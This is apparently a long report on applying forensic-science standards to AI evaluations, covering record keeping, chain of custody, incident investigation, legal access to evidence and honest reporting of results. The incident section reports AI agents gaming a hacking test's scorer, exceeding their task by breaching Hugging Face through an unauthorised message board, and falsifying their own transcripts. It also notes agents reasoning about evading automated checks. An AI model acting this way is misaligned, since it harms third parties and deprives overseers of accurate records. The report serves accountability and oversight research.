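METR already had a standard rule, so it couldn't be accused of choosing the figure it liked best. But the rule couldn't make up for missing data, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. When it judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

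The plan should specify how the team will look for cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success under any of these treatments. It can also provide for a second round, in which the team repairs the faulty tasks, clarifies the instructions and reruns the tasks. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so a second round might recover much of the missing data. The team should report the original score too.

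### What to keep

Evaluators should keep enough for someone else to rerun the test and to check the original result without rerunning it. The main records are:

- *Transcripts.* These should be complete, and include failed and excluded runs and the output of every tool the model used.
- *Settings and seeds.* A seed is a number that lets a computer repeat the same sequence of random choices.
- *Code.* The team should save the exact version of the harness and the scoring program.
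- *Grader outputs.* If a language model marks the answers, the team needs its version, its instructions and its full response to each answer, not just the mark.
- *A log of changes.* Each entry gives the date, the change, the reason and the effect on results.
- *Hashes.* A hash of each file, stored separately, lets anyone check later that the file is still the same.

Random seeds are less useful for language models than for ordinary programs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, for example because of how a provider groups requests. A rerun may therefore never reproduce the original transcript, which makes that transcript more valuable.

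The model is the hardest thing to keep, because the evaluator usually doesn't have a copy. The developer may withdraw it or change how it runs, and different hosts can run the same model differently enough to change its abilities. Some tests also need access that few people get. METR, for example, had a version of Sol without guardrails and could read its raw reasoning, so another team would need OpenAI's permission to reproduce that work.

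A regulator that bases a decision on a test could order the developer to preserve the tested version of the model and the software that runs it until the time for appeals has passed. Storing a model costs very little compared with training it, although every stored copy needs protection from theft.

### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is a record of who held or changed a piece of evidence, and when. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, known as SP 800-86, dates from 2006 and was written for organisations investigating their own computers. It divides the work into four phases, which also suit an AI evaluation:

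1. Collection means identifying, labelling and copying the data while protecting it from change. For an AI test, this includes transcripts and the state of the test computers, which may disappear when the run ends.
2. Examination means extracting the relevant parts by automated and manual methods. A program might search thousands of transcripts for signs of cheating, and a person would then read the ones it finds.
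3. Analysis means working out what those parts imply for the original question, such as whether a suspicious run counts as a success.
4. Reporting means explaining the results, the methods and what remains to be done, which a later section covers.

To maintain the chain of custody, NIST recommends logging everyone who has custody of the evidence, what they did with it and when. Analysts should work only on a copy, store the original securely, and compare their hashes to confirm that the two match. Where possible, one person alone should record and label what the team collects. If it is not yet clear whether the evidence will matter, the team should preserve it by default.

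NIST also recommends sending copies of logs to a separate, secure server so that intruders can't alter them. In a test of an AI agent, the model itself may be able to alter files on the test computer, so the harness should write its logs somewhere the model can't reach.

A transcript is easier to protect than a blood sample because anyone can copy it perfectly. However, the developer often runs the model on its own servers and hands over the transcripts afterwards. If the evaluator calculates a hash on receiving them, it can later show that nobody has changed them since, but not that the developer handed over all of them. Evaluators can partly solve this problem by sending the requests themselves and recording every reply as it arrives.

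### Why two tools that agree may both be wrong

Digital forensic examiners sometimes run a second program on the same evidence and treat agreement as confirmation. Kennedy, Bandara and Price (2020), in *Towards Increasing Trust in Expert Evidence Derived from Malware Forensic Tools*, object that both programs may make the same mistake. They accept that a second program can give weak support to a finding and helps reveal discrepancies. In Casey Anthony's 2011 trial in Florida, for instance, two programs for reading internet histories gave different results.

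AI evaluators make a mistake if they trust a score just because two language models judged the answers alike. Suppose each judge misses 20% of harmful answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. But both could miss the same 20%, perhaps because developers trained them on similar data. They would then agree on every harmful answer but catch no more of them than one judge would alone.

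High agreement between two judges is therefore better evidence of accuracy if they are known to make different mistakes. The only way to find out whether they do is to test both on answers experts have already marked. Kennedy and colleagues note that the Forensic Science Regulator's codes already required examiners to validate their software, estimate its uncertainty and report the reference data they tested it on.

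### What a radiology benchmark's files could not recover

*Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, July 2026) shows what can go wrong even when a researcher has kept many of the files. It examines Kozłowski's own comparison of five families of AI models that write reports on chest X-rays. Each family was supposed to report on 30 sets of images with each of two prompts, A and B, producing 300 reports in total. Kozłowski worked only from the saved files, without rerunning any model.

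The files were good enough to reveal many faults. One report was missing and two were empty, which left 297 usable reports, and the log had recorded the empty ones as successful. The software had shown the models four X-rays with black and white reversed. Of the 60 reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote, half were labelled prompt A and half prompt B, but the software had used a third prompt, C, for all of them because of an error in how one file imported the prompt from another.

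Kozłowski could also correct the statistics. The original analysis had removed missing entries separately for each model and prompt, then matched the remaining entries by position, so after the first gap it compared findings about different cases. Matching them by case raised the number of statistically significant differences from 18 to 20 out of 45.

That correction couldn't make the benchmark's comparisons reliable. Nobody can calculate how prompts A and B affected Claude, since Claude never received them. The files didn't record exactly which model versions the providers had used. Another language model had turned the reports into labels, but its raw responses and full settings were missing, and nobody had checked its labels against human readers' judgments. Kozłowski withdrew every claim about which model or prompt performed better.

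Keeping the prompt files wasn't enough to catch the error, because they contained the right prompts. The evaluator needs to record the text actually sent to the model, after all the software has processed it. Kozłowski points out that checking a single request would have exposed the error before the software produced 60 mislabelled reports. For the same reason, a team testing a model with its "safeguards off" should first send a request that the safeguards would normally block.

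Kozłowski proposes automatic checks at eight points, from the choice of cases and the exact prompts to the released files. A failed check would stop publication. The released software covers only some of the checks, and nobody has tried the full system on a new project. Hashes would help with several checks, but a matching hash shows only that two files are identical, not that their contents are good.

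This is one small benchmark audited by its creator, so we can't tell from it how common such faults are. But it shows that correct arithmetic and tidy labels are poor evidence that the intended test was run. After Kozłowski corrected the paper, the public archive still contained the old tables and model names, so even a careful reader could have checked the wrong version.

### What the international network recommends

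In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the network's members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. The network had finished its guidance on how to do this for automated tests by 24 July, when Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarised it in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Besides preregistration and full logs, its main recommendations are:

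- Split the test questions into separate sets. A handful (two to five, for example) are for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning.
- Record every attempt to improve elicitation, including the settings that the team discarded.
- Number each version of the evaluation so that every score can be traced to the version that produced it.
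- Start with small runs to find faults, and label each log as debugging, development or final.
- Compare early results with published scores. A large gap may mean that the provider is running a degraded version of the model.
- Read transcripts, particularly of failures and odd results. If a program searches them for cheating, check a sample of its findings against human judgements.

The suggested split can leave too few questions for a strong conclusion. With 500 questions, the final set would have 100 to 150. If the model gave no harmful answers to 100 independent questions, its harm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large set needs a smaller share for tuning. An evaluator should work out how many questions the claim requires and reserve those for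 the final set first.

The guidance also excludes much of what regulators care about, including red teaming, human uplift studies, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. It leaves out tests of agents too, though it says many of its practices apply to them. A regulator can use it to check an evaluator's records, but it sets no minimum standard for deciding whether a result is strong enough.

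Small teams may be unable to do everything on the list, and the network hasn't agreed on what they should do first. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice from France's AI institute to start by asking what decision the work will inform and which results would change that decision. The team can then begin with light tests and go deeper if they find something.

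### When the test itself is dangerous to share

Reproducing a test requires access to its questions, but publishing them can do harm. Detailed questions about making a biological weapon, or a list of working jailbreaks, could help an attacker. Publishing even harmless questions can spoil a test, because developers may train later models on them.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute addresses this conflict in *What information should AI evaluators share?* According to AISI's summary, the institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods, and to withhold only sensitive details such as weapons-related questions and jailbreak techniques.

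For biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information by how widely evaluators can share it. The research question belongs in the public tier, while specific weaknesses of a model and private datasets belong in the most restricted one. The Forum says high-level findings should normally be public, but not if they would confirm a specific new biological threat.

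Sorting information this way still leaves the problem of how outsiders can check a secret test. Evaluators have several options:

- *Let a second team see the questions in confidence.* This allows a full check of reproducibility, but the public has to trust both teams.
- *Have a public body hold the questions.* NIST has launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will start with few datasets and tasks, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results.
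- *Run the test in a sealed environment.* *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods of protecting both sides' secrets. Google DeepMind's trial in August 2026 was an attempt at this.
- *Publish a hash of the questions.* A reviewer who sees them later can confirm that they are the original ones. The hash reveals nothing about whether they are good questions.
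- *Publish a harmless version.* Other teams can use it to check the harness and the scoring, though it may be easier than the real test.
- *Replicate the test with new questions.* A second team of cleared experts can write its own questions from the same description of the skill. The first team never has to share its questions, and agreement between the two would also show that the result doesn't depend on one team's choices.

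Replication is the most informative of these options, but it costs the most and takes the longest. If the results disagree, the reason may also be unclear, since either set of questions could be flawed.

Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. Auditors found errors in FrontierMath and the SWE-bench tests because they could examine the problems and the marking. If a test has to stay secret, an independent expert should check every question and answer before the first run. An expert chosen by the developer should also be able to examine the test before a regulator uses the result to restrict a model. That expert should first sign an agreement not to pass the questions to the staff who train the developer's models.

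## Investigating an incident after it has happened

Incident investigators have to work with whatever records survived, whereas a team planning a test can decide in advance which records to keep. Investigators also can't choose the sample size, because the event happened once. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but they were reading one another's messages, so they are closer to one trial than to 700.

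An investigator has to work out which explanation best fits the traces. In forensic terms, her first opinions are investigative. She can form an evaluative opinion of an explanation if she then finds evidence other than what suggested it.

### How other investigators work

Air accident investigators follow international rules in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The Berkeley Protocol, from the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, is a guide to investigating war crimes and human rights abuses using public online material. The two fields have very different evidence but similar habits:

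- *Secure the evidence first.* Air investigators recover the flight recorders. Online investigators save a copy of a video and note where and when they found it, because the platform may delete it.
- *Build a timeline.* An air accident report starts with a history of the flight.
- *Keep several explanations open.* The Berkeley Protocol tells investigators to develop multiple working hypotheses and not to favour any of them.
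- *Corroborate.* Ten copies of one video are still one source. Investigators check who posted it, whether anyone altered the file, and whether its content matches other evidence.
- *Keep findings apart from blame.* Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Its standard report also separates facts from analysis and conclusions.

Investigators avoid assigning blame partly because people speak more freely when their answers won't be used to punish them. American law supports this by barring the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports. AI developers have no such protection when they describe their own mistakes.

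### Who set the terms of METR's investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced the investigation on 29 July and said the work would inform its own report. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

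*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven agreed questions, including which models were involved, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts come from the last week of that period. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI responded.

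The last exclusion is large. According to OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents taking the same hacking test that later led to the breach. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Air accident investigators would examine such a decision as closely as they would examine a broken part.

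A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, wanted outside investigators to have the NTSB's access and editorial independence. The NTSB can demand records by law. It lets airlines and manufacturers supply facts and experts, but does the analysis itself. METR depended on OpenAI's invitation. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

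METR had also called for much broader investigations than this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a second stage, where investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### What records the investigators saw

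The investigators spent six days on site over three visits, and the evidence improved greatly between visits. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. They also had a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission. To check how complete the transcripts were, they took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

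For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators could then match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their set. With a sample of that size, agents they never saw could still have written up to about 5% of the messages. The check also can't detect agents that communicated only by other routes, which the investigators believe carried a small share of the traffic.

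On the third visit, the investigators revised their numbers and learned for the first time that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain false records of what an agent did. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but skilful falsification would be harder to notice.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated parts of the timeline from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They checked this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

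The best corroboration came from Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own breach, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. The two companies had collected their records separately, so the match was strong evidence that they were investigating the same event. Agreement between OpenAI's report and METR's is weaker evidence, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and drew on METR's findings.

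### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which some tasks turned out to be impossible. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer, the program that would mark the agents' work. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The table compares how well each explanation fits the main traces.

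| Trace | If the agents wanted solutions | If they wanted to understand the scorer | Which explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents had already worked out the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them | Surprising, at least for agents that thought their task had no legitimate solution | Expected | The scorer |
| Agents downloaded private files about a similar test | Expected | Also expected, since the files might show how marking worked | Neither |
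| Of 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts | Expected to mention solutions | Expected to mention the scorer | The scorer, slightly |

METR's explanation fits better, mainly because of the first trace. The counts in the last row add little. All 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, so they may not resemble the ones that started it. A language model labelled about 60% of these agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart, so the 60% figure shouldn't be quoted as a measurement.

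GPT-5.6 Sol did the labelling, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no lies in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

Missed cases matter most for the report's more reassuring findings. The model's scans found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely about hiding from people. An earlier scan for deception had missed the falsified transcripts, so a scan that finds little deception is weak evidence that there was little. Planting known examples in the transcripts would have shown how often the model missed them.

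OpenAI's report has better evidence about why the agents started looking for ways to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. This fits the idea that agents turned to cheating when they got stuck. But stuck agents may also work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. The effect of being stuck can't easily be separated from the effect of working longer using the records alone.

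### What a re-run can add

To separate the possible explanations, a team could give some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, with the same time limit, and compare how many in each group look for a way out.

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task. In preliminary work, it found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get. This is good evidence that the software and instructions have a large effect, but it doesn't show that the same instructions would have restrained an agent with hundreds of other agents urging it on.

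A re-run may also fail to reproduce the behaviour, for several reasons:

- *The model may be unavailable.* OpenAI had stopped running the research model behind most of the attack by 25 July, before METR arrived.
- *The environment has changed.* OpenAI rebuilt the systems involved and closed the weaknesses that the agents had used.
- *The re-run may be too small.* Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. With 30,000 agents, at least one will do so 95% of the time. With 300 agents, the chance is only 3%.
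- *The model may recognise the situation.* A later model may have read about the breach in its training data and suspect a test.

A failed re-run is therefore weak evidence against an explanation unless the team can show that it recreated the conditions that mattered. Earlier events can provide some of the missing evidence. Agents had set up similar boards in May and June, and they started new ones the day after OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July with an empty system. A freak accident is unlikely to recur like that. However, OpenAI had trained the research model while an earlier board existed, so the July boards weren't a fully independent repeat.

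Investigators can also replay old transcripts through a new monitor, which doesn't require the original model. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so it should also test the monitoring on incidents that weren't used to develop it and report how often it raises false alarms. Someone also has to act on an alert, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

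### Getting evidence in a lawsuit

METR saw what OpenAI agreed to show it. A court can order a company to hand over records, but the person suing usually has to explain first why she needs them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes this as a Catch-22, because she needs to know what is inside the system to justify her request but can't find out until a court grants it. Many cases end or settle before trial for this reason.

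Courts have disagreed about whether defendants may examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused to give a defendant the code, reasoning that published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies were enough. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered disclosure, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that supported it.

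The New Jersey defendant had an unusual advantage because another court had already ordered the release of the code for a similar program, FST. Reviewers of that code found that FST left out some of the DNA data, an undocumented omission that could exaggerate the evidence of guilt. Without that earlier order, the defendant would have struggled to show why a description of the method wasn't enough. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

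Trade secrecy is a valid concern because a rival could copy the code, but courts can address much of it by letting only named experts see the material and forbidding them to share it. The argument that a description is enough is weaker, especially for a frontier model. Two models trained by almost the same method can behave differently, so a description of the method may not reveal the fault.

A developer may also update or retire the version of a model that caused the harm before anyone can examine it, and tests of its successor may not show the same fault. American companies have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal court can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company. But a routine update may not count as deliberate destruction, so the person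 suing should ask the company as early as possible to preserve the evidence.

OpenAI put the research model from the July breach in restricted storage, but a court could still order access to it. The case California brought in November may test how much access courts will allow. The state may need the company's internal messages more than the model, because its claim concerns how OpenAI kept control of its systems.

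Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. If a developer won't reveal a model's internals, the other side might learn as much from user logs and enough computing power to query the model many thousands of times. They propose that judges start from what the legal claim requires, then assess requests for access by relevance, proportionality and whether a reasonable alternative exists. Substitution is a sensible way to resolve many disputes, but queries might never have revealed the data that FST left out, because nobody would have known to look for it.

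### Letting the opposing party attack the software

Validation studies report how a program performs on average, but a defendant needs to know how it performs in a case like hers. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), Rediet Abebe and colleagues proposed that defence lawyers should be able to test the prosecution's software by searching for errors under conditions similar to those of the case.

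Suppose a DNA program used in a trial wrongly links innocent people to a sample in 0.1% of tests. Most of the test samples were large and contained DNA from two people, but the sample in the trial is small and contains DNA from four. The defence could run the program on hundreds of samples from four known people, varying the amount of DNA and how closely the people are related. If the error rate rises to 8% for samples like the one in the trial, the jury should hear that figure instead of the average.

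The prosecution could fairly object that anyone who searches long enough will find a failure. To address this, the two sides can agree beforehand on which conditions count as similar to the case. The defence can then search freely within those conditions and use new samples to measure the error rate wherever it finds a weakness.

The same right would be useful when a regulator relies on an automated judge to decide that a model's answers are harmful. The developer could look for harmless answers that the judge flags, and the regulator could look for harmful ones that the judge misses. Both would need permission to run the judge, and some software licences forbid running it. A regulator can avoid that problem by refusing to rely on any tool that the developer isn't allowed to test.

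## Reporting the result and its limits

A sound test can still mislead a regulator if the report overstates the result. In a well-documented example from forensic science, almost every FBI expert who compared hairs under a microscope overstated what the comparison meant.

### How the FBI's hair examiners overstated their evidence

Between 2009 and 2012, DNA tests helped clear three men convicted partly on FBI hair evidence. The FBI and the US Department of Justice then agreed to review old cases with two outside groups, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. According to The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, the four organizations first agreed on what the science could support, which gave the reviewers a common standard for judging each transcript.

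A hair examiner can say that a person might be the source of a hair, but not how probable that is, because nobody knows how many other people have hair that looks the same. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, list three kinds of statement that the reviewers counted as errors:

- The examiner said or implied that the hair came from one particular person.
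- The examiner gave a probability without data to support it.
- The examiner cited the number of hairs she had compared in her career as proof that she was right.

NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports the first results of the FBI's case review. The FBI had identified nearly 3,000 cases and reviewed about 500. In 268 of these, an examiner had testified against the defendant at trial, and the testimony contained erroneous statements in 257 (96%). Of the FBI's 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in court or in a written report. At least 35 of the 268 defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. A 2018 update found erroneous testimony in 93% of 484 cases.

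The 96% figure is the share of trials in which an examiner overstated the evidence. It does not measure how often the hair came from someone else, because an examiner could exaggerate a correct match or describe a wrong one carefully.

Cole and colleagues also report that erroneous statements were 86% more common in examiners' testimony than in written reports, and think the pressure to convict is the most plausible reason. Another possible reason is that testimony usually runs much longer than a report, which gives an examiner more chances to say something wrong. Checking only the written reports would have missed much of the problem. A regulator should therefore compare a developer's system card with its launch announcement and its executives' interviews, where the careful wording is most likely to be missing.

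### Why accurate wording can still mislead

The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Hair Discipline* (2020) has limited the department's examiners to three conclusions since March 2021: a person is included as a possible source of a hair, the person is excluded, or the comparison is inconclusive. An examiner who reports an inclusion must add that the hair could also have come from other people. Examiners may not claim a zero error rate, use phrases such as "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law requires it, or cite the size of their caseload as a measure of accuracy.

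The department has similar rules for other kinds of forensic evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Forensics, Justice, and the Case for Science-Based Decision Making* welcomes the lists of banned phrases in those rules but objects that the rules use statements of uncertainty to support claims of certainty. The hair rules avoid this problem because they don't allow an examiner to identify the source of a hair.

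But banning exaggerated wording doesn't stop readers from overestimating the evidence. Cole and colleagues studied 125 people whom courts had wrongly convicted at least partly on hair evidence. In most of these cases, the expert had used wording that the FBI review would have called appropriate, such as "consistent with". In 1985, a jury wrongly convicted Steven Avery of rape after an expert testified that a hair on his shirt was consistent with the victim's and conceded that this meant only that a common source was "not impossible".

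Other people can also drop the expert's caution. In the Central Park jogger case, an expert testified that hairs on one defendant's clothes "could have" come from the victim. The prosecutor then told the jury that a hair "matched".

Cole and colleagues conclude that appropriate testimony was just as damaging as erroneous testimony. Their data can't quite establish that, because they include only wrongful convictions, and nobody knows how many juries heard "consistent with" and acquitted. But the cases show that a true statement is not enough if it leaves readers to guess how strong the evidence is. "Could be the source" could mean that someone is one of ten possible sources or one of ten million.

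Many European laboratories express that strength as a likelihood ratio and use a scale to translate the ratio into words. In the example scale in the ENFSI guideline on evaluative reporting, a ratio between 2 and 10 is "weak support" for one proposition over the other, 10 to 100 is "moderate", 100 to 1,000 is "moderately strong" and 1,000 to 10,000 is "strong", with two levels above that.

Much AI evidence is modest by this scale. If a test detects a skill 90% of the time and raises false alarms 10% of the time, a null result has a ratio of 9 in favour of the model lacking the skill, which is weak support. Even 915 trials without harm, which take a lot of work, only reach the top of "moderate" as support for a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1%.

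Readers also misunderstand verbal scales. In mock-trial experiments that the psychologist Kristy Martire and her colleagues published in 2013 and 2014, people who read that evidence weakly supported the prosecution tended to treat it as favouring the defence. Their judgements were closer to what the expert meant when the strength of the evidence was given in numbers. A regulator could make the same mistake and read "weak support for the claim that the model lacks this skill" as evidence that the model has it.

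Readers often misread the number too, forgetting the prior odds and taking a likelihood ratio of 9 to mean that the model is nine times as likely to lack the skill as to have it. A report should therefore give the ratio, its verbal label and which hypothesis it supports, and state that the ratio is not the probability that the model is safe.

### What AI reporting standards ask for

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the Justice Department's binding rules, but they can choose from several voluntary standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a checklist, written after consulting 23 experts, for developers who publish chemical and biological test results. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) proposes a format for describing the circumstances of an evaluation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance (hosted by ISED, Canada's industry ministry) covers what evaluators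 should share. Kaur adds a template for reporting a null result.

| Standard | What it covers | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | The threat, test questions, marking, elicitation, scores, comparison with people, and interpretation | Whether the test was any good, and how to report red teaming or uplift studies |
| Audit Cards | Any evaluation | Who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, their access, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work | Technical details, which depend on the type of test |
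| Canadian guidance | Any evaluation | The purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | How much detail is enough |
| Kaur's template | Null results from red teaming | Counts, upper limits, and how often the procedure succeeds against dangerous and acceptable models | Who the evaluators are and who paid them |

STREAM's most useful requirement is that developers describe what results would have changed their conclusion and say whether they wrote these down beforehand. If a developer states in a model card that a score of 60% does not indicate a dangerous capability, but doesn't say what score would, readers can't tell whether any score could have changed its conclusion. STREAM also asks developers to report how long their staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether the staff disagreed about them.

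Audit Cards cover facts that technical reports often leave out. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points for completeness. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. None of the reports stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training or a new set of tools. A buyer needs that information when reading a report on GPT-6 Astra after GPT-6.2 Astra has replaced it.

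The Canadian guidance recommends a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 may be no better. The guidance reasonably treats overlapping intervals as a sign that there may be no real difference, but intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is statistically significant, especially if both models answered the same questions. A report that compares two models should therefore give an interval for the difference between their scores.

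Kaur calls the 22-field null-result template a minimum. Its fields include the unit that counts as one trial, the number of answers per prompt, and the strongest claim that the sample size can support. If a harm may be too rare to measure with repeated trials, the evaluator has to say so and name the other evidence used.

Kaur argues that laboratories already hold everything the template requires. They do have the counts, but they probably don't have some of the other figures, such as how often the procedure wrongly flags an acceptable model. An evaluator who lacks a figure should write "not measured" and explain why, because a made-up estimate is worse than a gap.

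### What three developers left out

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. All three cards came out between April and June that year, before STREAM did. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one benchmark because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking.

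Taken together, the three cards did fairly well. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one card, and eight of those were met fully. But individual benchmarks did much worse. OpenAI's best-reported benchmark met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met five of 19. Developers could therefore improve their cards a good deal by adopting one another's reporting practices.

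No card met the other seven criteria, and Reed and colleagues highlight three of them. No developer gave an example question from a benchmark, fully described its elicitation, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual benchmarks, but did not explain how they would combine into a judgement about the model.

An omission can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported in its system card that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. It disclosed that it had used a version with a single correct choice per question, but did not explain how this might affect the result. When the test's creators used their recommended version, in which a model has to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A regulator who read only the system card would have thought o3 was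 no better than o1 at solving these problems.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but not how skilled the model was. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They note that the experts' virology scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favours the model. Reports should therefore describe the test given to humans as carefully as the one given to the model.

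Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard, and many of the scores required judgement. They reduced the risk of error by having two people score most benchmarks independently and by letting the companies comment. They chose cards that were unusually detailed for the time, so other cards probably did worse.

All three cards are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was improving. Kaur's preliminary review from July 2026 suggests that developers commonly left out the exact counts behind their harm rates. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. But those documents include the 2023 card for Claude 2, so the finding isn't a fair measure of the newest cards either.

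### Rewriting "no harmful outputs were observed"

This sentence is the AI equivalent of "consistent with". It may be true, but it leaves out everything a regulator needs to judge its strength. Suppose it appears in the system card for an invented model, M-4, under a heading about biological weapons. A better version would read:

> On 3 November 2026, testers sent 520 requests to the release version of M-4 with its safeguards on, and collected one answer to each. Each request came from a different scenario in which a user with basic laboratory training asked in English for help with one step in producing a biological agent. Experts read all the answers and judged none harmful under a rule written beforehand. For single requests of this kind, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. Two testers had spent four days improving the requests on a separate practice set. With the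 safeguards off, M-4 gave harmful answers to 364 of the same 520 requests. The test did not cover longer conversations, repeated attempts or further training of the model.

The sentence about the safeguards changes the meaning most. M-4 gave harmful answers to 70% of the requests once the safeguards were off, so the test supports a claim about the safeguards, not about the model's underlying capabilities. Someone who read only "no harmful outputs were observed" might conclude that the model is unable to give harmful answers. The difference matters if the developer plans to release the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards. The same sentence also shows that the requests could elicit harmful answers and that the marking could detect them.

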